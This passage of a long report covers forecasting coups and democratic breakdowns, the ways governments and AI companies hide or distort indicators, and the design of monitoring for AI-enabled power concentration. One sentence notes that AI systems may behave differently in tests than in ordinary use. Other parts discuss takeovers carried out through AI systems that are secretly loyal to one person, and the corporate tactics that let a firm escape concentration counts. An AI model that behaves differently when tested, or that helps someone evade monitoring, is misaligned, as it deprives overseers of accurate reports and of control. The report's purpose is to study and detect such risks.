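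Even when an assistant is accurate, the company that runs it chooses which sources its users see. Search Engine Land (2026) describes a group of websites whose visits from ChatGPT fell from 448,412 to 213,345 in one month, probably because of a change to the model. It adds that many sites had lost half of their ChatGPT traffic when the model began to favour Wikipedia and Reddit. Newspapers also choose what their readers see, but separate newspapers seldom drop the same source at the same time. Auditors can track this by asking the leading assistants the same questions every month and recording how many outlets each one cites, and how many outlets they all cite.

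## How well coups and democratic breakdowns have been forecast

Counts of suppliers, officials or drone operators would be most useful if they could be used to predict a seizure of power. Nobody has tested whether they can, but political scientists have spent decades forecasting coups, civil wars and democratic breakdowns from national data. Their models identify the riskiest countries fairly well, though most of the countries flagged in any given year stay stable.

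### Building a country forecast

Forecasters start by defining the event, and the definition limits what they can warn of. Many coup forecasts use a list by Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, which counts illegal and overt attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting executive. This excludes a sitting president who uses the army to stay in office after losing an election, so a model trained on the list is not trained to predict such cases. Forecasters of democratic decline can use V-Dem's autocratization episodes instead, but an episode need not end in dictatorship. *Episodes of regime transformation*, by Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, counts 680 episodes of democratization or autocratization between 1900 and 2019. Only 32 per cent of them turned an autocracy into a democracy or the reverse.

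The forecasters then build a table with one row, called a country-year, for each country in each year. The row for Mali in 2018 might record its infant mortality, its type of government, the number of recent coups and whether another coup followed within two years. The forecasters fit a model to past rows to estimate how closely each predictor is associated with the event. They test the model on later years that were not used to fit it, because a flexible model can fit the past perfectly and still forecast badly. Finally, they enter the newest data and rank countries by risk. Predictive Heuristics, for example, trained a coup model on data from 1960 to 2018 and used figures for 2019 to estimate each country's risk in 2020.

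### From four predictors to four hundred

The best-known model comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the Central Intelligence Agency. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues published it in 2010 in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*. Its forecasts, made two years ahead, cover the start of civil wars, genocides or political mass killings, and "adverse regime changes". Most of these changes are falls of at least six points within three years on the 21-point Polity scale, so slow democratic erosion does not count.

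The model has only four predictors: the type of government, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. The type of government matters most. Partial democracies split into hostile factions had odds of instability about 37 times those of full autocracies (95 per cent interval 13.5 to 101). More complicated models, including neural networks, did not forecast substantially better.

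Goldstone and colleagues fitted the model to 117 onsets of instability and 351 stable country-years from the same regions and years. It classified about 80 per cent of each group correctly. Among the tenth of the sample with the highest scores, 87 per cent had an onset. That share would be lower across all country-years, because the researchers built a sample in which a quarter of the cases were onsets, while onsets occurred in only 1.9 per cent of country-years worldwide.

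A more realistic test covered every eligible country from 1995 to 2004, using only earlier data for each forecast. Of the 21 onsets, 18 were in countries the model had placed in the riskiest fifth. But that fifth contained 251 country-years, of which 233 stayed stable, so only 7 per cent had an onset. The riskiest tenth included 14 of the onsets, and about 11 per cent of its country-years had one.

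Even this test overstates the model's accuracy somewhat, because Goldstone and colleagues had chosen the four predictors using data up to 2003. They added four of the 21 onsets only afterwards, and the model placed three of those in the riskiest fifth. This is encouraging, but it rests on very few cases.

*Varieties of Forecasts* (Morgan, Beger and Glynn, 2019) introduced V-Dem's model for forecasting "adverse regime transitions", meaning any move down V-Dem's four-step scale, which runs from liberal democracy to closed autocracy. The model uses over 400 variables, and its forecast covers the next two years and averages three machine-learning models. The researchers tested it by training the models on data from 1970 to 2009 and using 2010 data to forecast 2011–12. They then added a year and repeated the test.

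That test probably overstates how well the model would do in live use. V-Dem's *V-Forecast* uses version 12 of the dataset, which came out in 2022, so hindsight could have influenced its expert ratings for 2010. A forecaster working in 2010 would have had only the judgements available then.

CoupCast, which began at the non-profit One Earth Future, used frequently updated data about leaders and elections. Forecasts based on such data can reflect a disputed election long before forecasts based on annual data can. According to CoupCast, the project moved to the University of Central Florida in December 2021, and its contributors planned to relaunch it in spring 2025. Its original estimates stop at August 2021.

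The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (ViEWS), run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, forecasts deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. It combines models, each built around a theme such as the economy or political institutions, and weights them differently. *Electoral Vulnerability Index 2025* (Randahl, Leis and Gåsste, 2025) adopts this design to forecast electoral violence from V-Dem, Digital Society Project and World Bank data.

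The Early Warning Project, a joint effort of the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, forecasts mass killings within countries. According to the museum, its model identifies countries that now resemble those where a mass killing began within two years. The project defines a mass killing as armed groups killing at least 1,000 non-combatants within a year because of their group identity. The Wire's *India among top countries at risk of mass atrocities* reports that the December 2025 edition ranked 168 countries and put India's risk at 7.5 per cent, the highest among those without large-scale violence already under way.

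The Early Warning Project's *About the Statistical Risk Assessment* treats the top 30 countries as high-risk. On average, only one or two countries a year have a new mass killing, according to the project's *Statistical Risk Assessment 2022-23* (2022). That makes two to four over a two-year forecast. Even if all of them were in the top 30, at least 26 of the 30 would normally have no new mass killing.

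| System | Event | How far ahead | Latest forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstone and colleagues | Civil war, mass political killing or sudden regime change | Two years | Published test ends in 2004 |
| V-Dem | Fall to a lower regime category | Within two years | 2022–23, still on its site in May 2026 |
| CoupCast | Coup | Monthly updates | August 2021 |
| ViEWS | Deaths in armed conflict | Up to three years | Updated monthly |
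| Early Warning Project | Mass killing | Within two years | 2025–26 |

The two forecasting systems that have been kept up to date predict violence. The systems that predict coups and declines in democracy, which are more closely related to power concentration, have stopped publishing or fallen years behind.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that each year 2 per cent of 180 countries have a coup or breakdown. An alarm has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, which is better than the Task Force's model managed on stable countries. In an average year, the results would be:

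| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 2.9 | 17.6 | 20.5 |
| No alarm | 0.7 | 158.8 | 159.5 |
| Total | 3.6 | 176.4 | 180 |

About 3 of the 21 alarms are right, a precision of 14 per cent. An alarm still raises the estimated risk from 2 to 14 per cent, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.5 per cent. Catching every event would increase the precision only to 17 per cent. Raising the specificity to 99 per cent would increase it to 62 per cent, because nearly all the errors come from the large group of stable countries.

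Precision also depends on how common adverse transitions are. V-Dem reports that the share of countries with an adverse transition ranges from about 1.4 to 10 per cent, depending on the year. With the same sensitivity and specificity, precision would be 10 per cent in the year with the lowest share and 47 per cent in the year with the highest.

Researchers often summarise accuracy with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with an event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not depend on how common the event is, so a model that forecasts a rare event can have a high AUC and still produce mostly false alarms.

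V-Dem's model had an AUC of 0.85 in tests on the 2010s. This means that, on average, 15 per cent of the countries without an event rank above a country that has one. With 169 countries and a base rate of 4 per cent, that is about 24 countries. AUC doesn't take the base rate into account, but the area under the precision-recall curve does. It is roughly the average precision over all levels of sensitivity. V-Dem reports 0.45 on this measure, which is much better than the 0.04 expected from guessing, but much less impressive than an AUC of 0.85 sounds.

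Some countries counted as false alarms have an onset later. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half of the countries entering the riskiest tenth have an onset within five years, and nearly 70 per cent within ten. A constant yearly risk of 11 per cent would give about the same five-year figure (1 − 0.89⁵ = 44 per cent). Such a warning helps an aid agency plan for the decade but is of little use to a parliament deciding what to do this month.

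### African coups

V-Dem's first forecast, for 2019 and 2020, named the Philippines, Fiji, Mali, Hungary and Guatemala as the five countries most at risk, according to Swissinfo. Soldiers overthrew Mali's president in August 2020. V-Dem's 2020 report classified Hungary as an electoral autocracy, although different editions of the data date that change differently. Two apparent successes among five countries is a good result for such a rare event. V-Dem (2019) presented the list as "an invitation for action", which makes it hard to score, because a country that acted on the warning and avoided a decline would count as a false alarm.

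CoupCast's original estimates end just before most of the recent African coups, so they can't be used to judge how well the system would have forecast them. Soldiers seized power in Guinea in September 2021, in Sudan that October, in Burkina Faso twice in 2022, and in Niger and Gabon in 2023.

Students at the London School of Economics later built a model on data for 150 countries from 1980 to 2024, described in *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* The military's influence in government is by far the strongest predictor, and a coup in the previous five years adds about 10 percentage points to the risk. The model gave Burkina Faso a high risk for 2022 because nine of the ten past cases most like it had led to coups. The students knew about the Burkina Faso coups when they built the model, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast published beforehand. A recent coup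 also could not have served as a warning for Guinea, whose previous successful coup was in 2008.

### The Arab uprisings and the loss of accuracy

The Arab uprisings of 2011 exposed a weakness in the Task Force's approach. The approach assigns low risk to full autocracies unless other conditions are bad, but the uprisings began under autocrats, some of whom had ruled for decades.

In *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019), Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues tested the model over different periods. Its accuracy varied widely and peaked in 1995–2004, the decade that Goldstone and colleagues had used to validate it. It did relatively poorly in more recent years, and the Arab uprisings alone do not explain the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

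A good test result therefore holds only for a limited time. Refitting a model every year helps if the old predictors still matter but with different weights, and does not help if a new cause is missing from the data or is so recent that there are only one or two cases to learn from. V-Dem's published accuracy figures cover the 2010s, so they do not show how well its model would do in the 2020s.

### Backsliding in rich democracies

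Forecasting models have been built on few cases of rich democracies failing. Of the 141 instability episodes that Goldstone and colleagues list for 1955–2003, only three were in Western Europe: France in 1958, Greece in 1967 and the United Kingdom from 1971 (the Northern Ireland conflict). None was in the United States or Canada. Their article classifies all members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as full democracies.

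The LSE model missed both the assault on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the storming of Brazil's government buildings in January 2023. The students fairly describe this as a limit of the method's scope, because measures of military influence and regime type do not capture political rhetoric or weakening electoral norms. But that scope excludes the route to power concentration that matters most in the United States.

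V-Dem's definition of an adverse transition includes a move from liberal to electoral democracy, which V-Dem recorded for the United States in 2025. But its public forecasts stopped at 2023, so none can be compared with that outcome.

For countries whose risk has always looked low, changes in risk may be more informative than its level. The LSE students calculate how many standard deviations a country's current risk is above its own average. In 2024, Haiti's was 1.57 above, although its estimated probability of a coup, 0.3, looked low by the model's standards. The students report that a coup followed within weeks. However, if risk scores were normally distributed around each country's average, about 6 per cent would exceed 1.57 by chance, which would mean about nine alarms a year among 150 countries.

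V-Dem's Watchlist of countries close to an episode also responds to change. According to Democracy Without Borders, the 2026 list includes Bulgaria, Cyprus and Portugal, all EU members. Declines are still the exception. When it released the data, V-Dem's steering committee noted that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015 (V-Dem).

### Which institutions decline first

If institutions usually decline in the same order, the first to decline could serve as leading indicators. *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025) examined 63 episodes of democratic decline between 1900 and 2022, comparing 31 variables in pairs to establish the general order. Horizontal accountability (checks on the government by parliaments, courts and oversight bodies) generally declined first, followed by diagonal accountability (the media and civil society) and then vertical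 accountability (elections and parties). In the current wave of autocratization, the media and civil society have tended to decline later than in earlier periods.

The American scores fit this order so far, but V-Dem may exaggerate the pattern because it scores elections only in election years. If a government started to undermine the electoral authorities a year after a vote, some of the damage would not appear in the scores until the next election.

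The order in which institutions weaken is more useful for deciding what to monitor than for predicting the outcome. Sato and colleagues found a remarkably similar sequence in the democracies that survived and in those that broke down, so a weakened parliament is not evidence of which outcome will follow. All 63 cases were declines, so to calculate the precision of a fall in parliamentary oversight as a warning sign, researchers would also need to count the countries where oversight fell and nothing else followed.

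### What carries over to AI-enabled takeovers

Statisticians estimate a predictor's weight by comparing cases in which the predictor differed. No government has yet seized power with an AI workforce, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the weight of, for example, the share of police work done by machines. An analyst could add that share to a coup model but would have to choose its weight by judgement. The result would look like a statistical forecast but would depend on the analyst's opinion about the variable that mattered most.

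The absence of AI-enabled coups is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If 180 countries went three years without one (540 country-years), the yearly risk per country could still be as high as 0.55 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, or about one coup a year worldwide. This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, but it should rise if AI becomes able to do the work of soldiers and officials.

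Wealth and long experience of democracy may also protect countries less than they have in the past. The LSE students suggest that full democracies have few coups because voters can remove leaders peacefully and because other countries would punish the plotters heavily. Those reasons could still hold after automation. But if rich democracies are also safe because a plotter would need the cooperation of many educated officials and professional soldiers, AI could remove that protection without changing a country's income or its age as a democracy. A model trained on past data would still rate the country as safe. Low infant mortality, one of the Task Force's four predictors, would be especially misleading because it does not measure who controls the police.

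Warning time could shrink too. The Task Force's model was about 75 per cent accurate even with data from four years before an onset, because its predictors change slowly. A takeover that took only months could be over before the next annual data came out. But the preparations for a fast takeover might still be slow. An army needs years to buy automated systems and train people to maintain them, and budgets and contracts can reveal some of these preparations. A warning system for AI-enabled coups should therefore combine yearly data on such preparations with much more frequent data on orders, dismissals and changes to access rights.

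Modelling different kinds of takeover separately should also help. Djuve's *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* describes monthly models that forecast up to three years ahead. They distinguish between coups, self-coups (in which a leader already in office seizes more power), popular uprisings, and liberalization guided by the incumbent. The data include over 2,000 regime changes across more than 230 years. Self-coups are the closest historical match for a president who uses loyal AI systems to escape the checks on his office. No existing category fits a company executive who does the same through government software that is secretly loyal to him.

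### Expert forecasts and tournaments

Human judgement is an obvious substitute because people can consider causes that have no history in the data. In expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists for the probability of an event, and often for their reasons. But knowing a subject, such as how a military command system works, does not guarantee good forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades and found that, on average, the experts did little better than simple rules such as assuming no change.

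Forecasting tournaments test accuracy by scoring many people on the same questions. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* summarises research showing that some people, called superforecasters, consistently out-predict other experts and that training improves forecasts. Much of that evidence comes from a tournament sponsored by American intelligence between 2011 and 2015, whose questions mostly concerned events within about a year. This evidence does not establish that the same people could forecast an unprecedented kind of coup ten years ahead.

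Forecasting skill is also hard to measure when events are rare. Tournaments commonly use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In the example with 180 countries, someone who gave every country 2 per cent would score 0.0196 in an average year. Someone who used the much more useful alarm, giving 14 per cent to the flagged countries and 0.5 per cent to the rest, would score about 0.0177. But in a year with only one coup, the forecaster with the alarm would score worse even if the coup happened in a flagged country, so it could take many years to tell the two forecasters apart.

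Breaking a takeover into steps gives forecasters questions that can be resolved sooner, but the combined probability can be too uncertain to serve as an alarm. Suppose forecasters see a 10 per cent chance that a leader gains direct command of an automated force, a 30 per cent chance that courts and parliament then fail to restrain him, and a 5 per cent chance that he then uses the force to stay in power. Multiplying these gives 0.15 per cent. If each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 1.2 per cent.

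Forecasts of the individual steps toward a coup or democratic breakdown are more useful than forecasts of the outcome itself. Forecasters could estimate whether a defence ministry will remove a required approval within a year, or whether a government will obey a particular court order by a fixed date. Such events happen often enough for forecasters to build a track record, and a sudden rise in the estimates could prompt an investigation months before the annual data came out. Statistical models could supply a starting point, such as how often governments defied similar orders in the past, and forecasters could adjust it for whatever AI has changed.

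## How those being watched can hide or distort the indicators

Forecasters usually take their data as given, but a government that is escaping the checks on its power also produces many of the figures that would show it doing so. AI companies supply much of what outsiders know about their models. Either can report false figures, withhold or delete data, move an activity to where nobody counts it, satisfy a measure while defeating its purpose, or pressure the people who do the measuring.

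### Growth figures and night-time light

False reporting is hard to prove without a second source that the reporter doesn't control. For economic growth, one such source is satellite measurement of light at night, because busier economies give off more light and no government can easily fake that across a whole country. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, measured how much reported GDP rises when a country's light rises by 1 per cent. If governments reported honestly and light tracked activity equally well everywhere, that increase in GDP should be the same in democracies and autocracies.

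Across 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, the same increase in night-time light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. By the main estimate, autocracies overstated their yearly growth by about 35 per cent. At that rate, true growth of 2 per cent would be reported as 2.7 per cent, and after twenty years the economy would look about 15 per cent larger than it was.

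The gap might arise because autocracies have economies that produce less light, although Martinez controlled for many such differences. Its timing is stronger evidence of exaggeration. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), he found that the gap was larger in years of low growth, before elections and after a country had lost its eligibility for foreign aid. Governments have more reason to exaggerate at these times. A country's mix of industries would not explain the larger gap before elections, because it does not change with the electoral calendar. The method yields only an average, so it cannot show which governments lied. It also uses democracies as the benchmark, so if they exaggerate too, the true overstatement is larger.

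### How China's ranking returned to 78

*Doing Business* was an annual World Bank report that ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), which the bank commissioned from a law firm, reconstructs how staff came to alter the report's data.

In October 2017 the finished draft of the World Bank's Doing Business 2018 report ranked China 85th, down from 78th. The bank was negotiating a capital increase in which it expected China to play a key role, and Chinese officials had complained about the ranking for months. Aides to the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had the team try adding Hong Kong's data, which would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the chief executive, ruled that out for political reasons. Using only the better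 of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores didn't work either, because other countries would also have risen. A small group then searched for data points open to "reasonable question." It returned China to 78th by changing three of them, including the credit China got for a law whose effect experts disputed.

An outside expert who checked the new score for that law might have found it defensible. The manipulation was evident from the order of events, because managers chose the result before they chose the judgements behind it. Any measure that relies on expert judgement has borderline answers like this, so a record of who changed an answer, and when, is as important as the answer.

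Machen and colleagues found no proof that Kim ordered the changes, and did not suggest that Chinese officials had acted improperly. Georgieva rejected the findings about her role (Devex, *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*). By then she led the International Monetary Fund, whose board said its own review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role (Kurtenbach, 2021, *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*). The changes are not in doubt, because the World Bank published corrected data and discontinued the report. The Bank dates the first internal complaint to June 2020, two years and eight months after the changes to China's data.

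### Datasets that end and reports that shrink

A government that stops publishing data runs less risk of exposure than if it published false numbers. Since 2025, American agencies have stopped collecting or publishing many kinds of data, but estimates of how many vary widely. Press reports often cite 3,000 datasets. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?* traces that figure to a counter on a government website, which rose by 6,000 in one month of 2025 and fell by 2,000 the next. Its own count, which includes only terminations supported by primary evidence, stood at 28 data products in July 2026.

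One discontinued federal dataset bears directly on power concentration. NOTUS's *Federal Data Is Disappearing* reports that the National Law Enforcement Accountability Database recorded misconduct by federal officers until President Trump told the Justice Department to suspend it. Congress's research service recorded the closure, rather than the agency that ran the database. Outside groups have rebuilt some other lost datasets, but they can't rebuild this one, because federal agencies hold the misconduct files.

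A government can also keep publishing a report but remove much of its content. The US State Department's human rights reports covering 2024 were less than half their usual length. According to Freedom House's *Assessing the Damage from Changes to the US State Department's Human Rights Reports*, they left out the sections on election abuses, government corruption and freedom of assembly. The Intercept (2025) counted 9 pages on Israel, the West Bank and Gaza, down from 103, and 11 on El Salvador, down from 44. The department said it had "streamlined" the reports to match what the law requires (WGCU, *State Department slashes its annual reports on human rights*, 2025). That could explain why every report got shorter, but not why the department found no credible reports of significant abuses in El Salvador, which had agreed to imprison people deported from the United States.

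### Pressure on the people who measure

The Soviet government executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because it disliked their findings. Milder penalties can also discourage statisticians from publishing unwelcome numbers. On 1 August 2025, Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), hours after it published a weak jobs report that he called rigged (Economic Policy Institute, *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*).

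Trump offered no evidence, and nobody has shown that the figures were manipulated afterwards. In the 2026 Straight Arrow News article *Trump claims US economic data is 'rigged.'*, two former BLS commissioners, one appointed by a Republican president and one by a Democrat, say the data is still trustworthy. One of them, Erica Groshen, belongs to a group of former officials and expert users who check the figures and keep in touch with staff inside the bureau. It is reassuring that the group has not raised an alarm so far, because its members know what manipulation would look like.

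The bureau has also lost many staff, as has the Census Bureau (Heckman, 2026, *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin*). An administration official dismissed a report on the weakened agencies as "typical swamp lobbying" (Federal News Network, 2025, *'Bedrock' federal data sets are disappearing, as statistical agencies face upheaval*). Whatever the motive for the cuts, an understaffed agency makes more mistakes, which its critics can then cite as proof of rigging.

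Monitors outside government depend on their funders. Nearly half of the democracy organisations surveyed for the Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025) had received at least half of their budgets from the United States before it cut foreign aid, and some have closed. Freedom House lost the grant for its China Dissent Monitor, which recorded protests and the Communist Party's response to them, and the website went offline. The cuts applied to foreign aid in general, so they were probably not an attempt to hide Chinese protests, but they left the same gap in the data as a deliberate attempt would have.

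An index is safer if it doesn't depend on government funding. Freedom in the World, Freedom House's main democracy index, takes none, and its 2026 edition was able to give the United States its lowest score since the index began (L'Orient Today, *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index*). Private donors can also withdraw, so several small donors protect an index better than one large one.

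### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once officials use it for control. Goodhart's law, as usually stated today, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report shows how an indicator can be distorted without anybody altering the data. The bank sold governments advice on reforms, including on topics that the report scored. After a disappointing result for China, the bank's leaders and Chinese officials set up advisory projects to improve it. Such reforms may still help businesses, but the score was a poor guide to whether they did. In 2015 Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the report's figures for how long procedures should legally take with the times companies reported. The two were barely related, so a country could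 rise in the ranking by shortening a legal deadline that its officials ignored.

Those being watched can distort several indicators of AI-enabled power concentration. For example, if a law requires a human to approve every match that a surveillance system sends to the police, a department can assign one officer to approve 1,000 matches in an eight-hour shift. The share of matches with human approval would be 100 per cent, but the officer would have only about 29 seconds to check each one. The share she rejects would be a better indicator of whether she is checking them properly. If that share became a target, however, the department could give her a quota of rejections to meet.

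### Leaders who choose what nobody counts

Closer monitoring can also move misconduct elsewhere. In 2008 Nahomi Ichino and Matthias Schündeln sent observers to randomly chosen voter registration centres in Ghana. Registrations grew less at centres with observers, which suggests that the observers deterred fraud. But some of the fraud seems to have moved to nearby centres without observers.

Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, consider whether national leaders switch to forms of manipulation that are harder to detect, which could help explain why objective counts show little democratic decline while experts report a lot. Suppose stuffing ballot boxes gains a ruler 5 points of the vote, bullying broadcasters gains him 3, and getting caught at either loses him 10. If observers catch ballot stuffing 60 per cent of the time and bullying 5 per cent of the time, stuffing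 loses him 1 point on average (5 − 0.6 × 10) and bullying gains him 2.5 (3 − 0.05 × 10). A strategic ruler would therefore bully broadcasters instead, and counts of ballot stuffing would fall even though the election was still unfair.

The claim that rulers switch to less visible methods can explain away any lack of evidence. Little and Meng say that they cannot rule it out, but that the existing evidence does not justify using it to claim major backsliding. Researchers could test the claim by checking whether pressure on broadcasters increases most where election monitoring has recently improved, as it should if rulers are switching methods.

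### An AI company that escapes the count

A company might own 40 per cent of a country's AI compute, while five competitors own 12 per cent each. It could transfer its data centres to four affiliates with different names, keep its best model for its own staff, and supply the defence ministry through three resellers.

| Indicator | What outsiders record | The actual position |
|---|---|---|
| HHI for compute | 1,120 | 2,320 |
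| Best model's test score | 80, level with competitors | 90, for staff only |
| Company's contracts with the ministry | None | It supplies every critical system |

The market appears to go from highly to moderately concentrated by US standards, although the same people control the same chips. Companies set up affiliates to finance buildings, withhold models for safety reasons and sell through resellers because procurement rules favour doing so, so none of these steps has to be illegal or even deceptive.

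Even a careful dataset can miss relationships between companies. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* relies on public documents, and Cen and colleagues warn that press releases can omit or misrepresent these relationships. They also point out that there is no settled rule for what counts as a single organisation, so one analyst may count Google DeepMind separately and another as part of Google. To remove errors from the 15,406 names in their raw data, they merge similar names and drop any that appear in fewer than three entries, which leaves 4,520. This is sensible, but it would count an affiliate with an unrelated name as a separate company and drop an affiliate that seldom appeared in the news.

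AI systems may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, so a developer could honestly report a test result that gives a false impression of what its model can or will do.

### Sources that are costly to fake together

The best protection is to compare sources that different people control. A liar who has an even chance of deceiving each of three independent sources has a one in eight chance of deceiving all three. Comparing sources can also improve the behaviour of those being watched. American embassies used to publish their own air-quality readings, which residents could compare with local officials' figures. The Federation of American Scientists cites research linking the embassy readings to substantial falls in pollution. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* suggests that observers who routinely corrected growth figures with satellite data could push governments to report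 better.

However, sources that look separate may share an origin. The State Department's reports drew on local civil society groups, and Freedom House says many of the groups they cited have scaled back sharply after losing federal money. Any index that relied on the same groups would become less reliable at the same time.

Physical traces work well for detecting ownership hidden behind different names. The imaginary company's data centres draw the same electricity whoever owns them on paper, so analysts could uncover the 40 per cent share by adding up electricity use by site and then looking for shared directors, lenders or engineers. But electricity use cannot show whether the chips are training a secret model or choosing advertisements. Detailed maps of electricity use can also help saboteurs.

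Any check will sometimes flag innocent companies. Suppose 2 of 100 companies hide compute, and a check catches 90 per cent of those that do but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag about seven companies, five of them innocent. If companies were flagged only when they failed two independent checks of this quality, there would be only about one false accusation in every four rounds of checking all 100 companies, and a company hiding compute would still be caught 81 per cent of the time.

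In 2019 Simeon Djankov, a senior World Bank official, suspected Azerbaijan's government of influencing the people who supplied the country's data for *Doing Business*. His team reviewed the data and confirmed most of the reforms, but he had it leave three out of the score. Azerbaijan fell off the list of countries that had improved most. Djankov maintained that this was the right decision, but several employees thought he had a grudge.

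### Audits, insiders and secret measures

Random audits help because the company doesn't know which site to clean up. If it hides something at one of its 20 sites and auditors visit five at random each year, they have a 25 per cent chance of picking that site in any one year and a 76 per cent chance over five years. Auditors can only pick sites on their list, so somebody other than the company has to supply it. Audits can also lead people to switch to another form of misconduct. When Benjamin Olken raised the chance of an audit from 4 to 100 per cent for road projects in Indonesian villages, missing spending fell by about 8 percentage points, but officials hired more of their relatives.

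Insiders who feel safe can reveal what no outside source shows. The staff who altered the World Bank's data knew it was wrong, but they told the managers above Djankov only after he had left. Some were on short contracts and feared losing the right to live in the United States. Insiders therefore need secure jobs and visas as well as a way to report. But some reports will be mistaken or malicious, and investigating them can harm innocent people.

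Keeping an indicator secret makes it harder to target. Machen and colleagues recommended that nobody outside the *Doing Business* team should see the rankings until they were final. But secret rules also give more discretion to whoever applies them. Djankov justified leaving out Azerbaijan's reforms by citing an unwritten rule that some of his colleagues had never heard of. A monitor could avoid this by giving its method to an outside auditor before collecting any data, and publishing the method a year later.

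### Missing data and the cost of watching

Treating missing data as a warning reduces the benefit of hiding it, but most gaps have innocent causes. The BLS postponed its January 2026 jobs report because Congress had not agreed on funding (Wallace, 2026, *January jobs report will be delayed due to partial government shutdown*). Freedom House dropped 34 countries from its internet survey because it lost funding, not because of anything those countries had done.

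When a government stops publishing a dataset, the Federation of American Scientists asks whether this goes beyond the normal turnover of statistics. It does not count the end of official GDP figures for metropolitan areas, because the agency explained its reasons, still publishes the county figures and gave users a tool for adding them up. The government closed the misconduct database without doing any of these things, and the database covered its own officers. American agencies must give public notice before they change many surveys, but usually not before they end one. If the law required notice and a reason whenever an agency ended a dataset, ending one without them would be much better evidence of concealment.

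Monitoring also requires surveillance. The investigators who examined China's ranking collected about five million documents from bank employees and used door records to show that one manager reached her office seven minutes after leaving the main building. Few people would object to that after a scandal. But a permanent system with the same reach over AI companies and ministries would hold the messages and track the movements of thousands of people, and a government that took control of it could use it to find the next whistleblower. Monitors can limit this danger by collecting facts about offices and sites, such as how many people must sign an order or how much power a building draws, and by letting only investigators with a court order obtain personal messages.

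## Designing a dashboard and deciding when to act

A dashboard would bring together measures of suppliers, data access, oversight and automated force. Each measure would have an action threshold, a value at which a named body must take a specified action. Nobody appears to run a dashboard that covers both companies and governments. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a proposal for a combined measure, found no existing index that tracks how AI shifts power over time. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, listed "situation monitoring" among the work the grant-maker wanted to fund. It suggested tracking secret agreements between governments and developers, AI in critical government functions, and changes to developers' internal policies.

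### The nearest existing efforts

*The AI Power Disparity Index* treats power as a relation between two actors. For each pair, it would record what resources one actor has, how it can use them, which of the other's actions it can change and by how much, and what burden this puts on each side. Experts would choose the indicators in repeated anonymous surveys, so that a famous professor or a large company could not dominate the discussion. The starting list of actors has four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. The proposal allows for splitting these groups. Without a split, the index would not show a president taking power from parliament, because both would count as government.

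Published monitors cover parts of the subject. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) has nine chapters, on subjects from research to public opinion, but none on power concentration. Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Pluralism Monitor* (2026) maps which news sources AI systems cite, rank and leave out, and began releasing its first country databases in June. The OECD's *Analysis Warns of AI Infrastructure Concentration Risks* (2026) comes from an incident monitor that drew on press articles and recorded a risk but no harm so far. Asymmetric Intelligence's *Concentration Index* (2026) looks most like a dashboard. It rates concentration in compute as "extreme", but an automated system produces the index and the site labels all its data "AI-Unverified".

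Financial regulators have gone furthest in officially monitoring dependence on AI suppliers, and they find it difficult. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) covers the monitoring methods of 28 authorities from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most of their reporting schemes are voluntary, their definitions of AI differ, and few authorities ask firms which AI applications are critical. A voluntary monitor of ministries and AI developers should expect worse data, because it would lack the legal power these regulators have over the firms they watch.

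### Famine phases, warning levels and causal maps

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) sorts areas into five phases, from minimal food insecurity to famine. Analysts from the government, UN agencies and charities use shared evidence to agree on an area's phase. An area is in a given phase if at least 20 per cent of its people are in that phase or a worse one. For famine, at least 20 per cent of households must face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 per cent of children must be acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 must be dying each day from hunger, alone or combined with disease. A committee of independent experts reviews any finding of famine.

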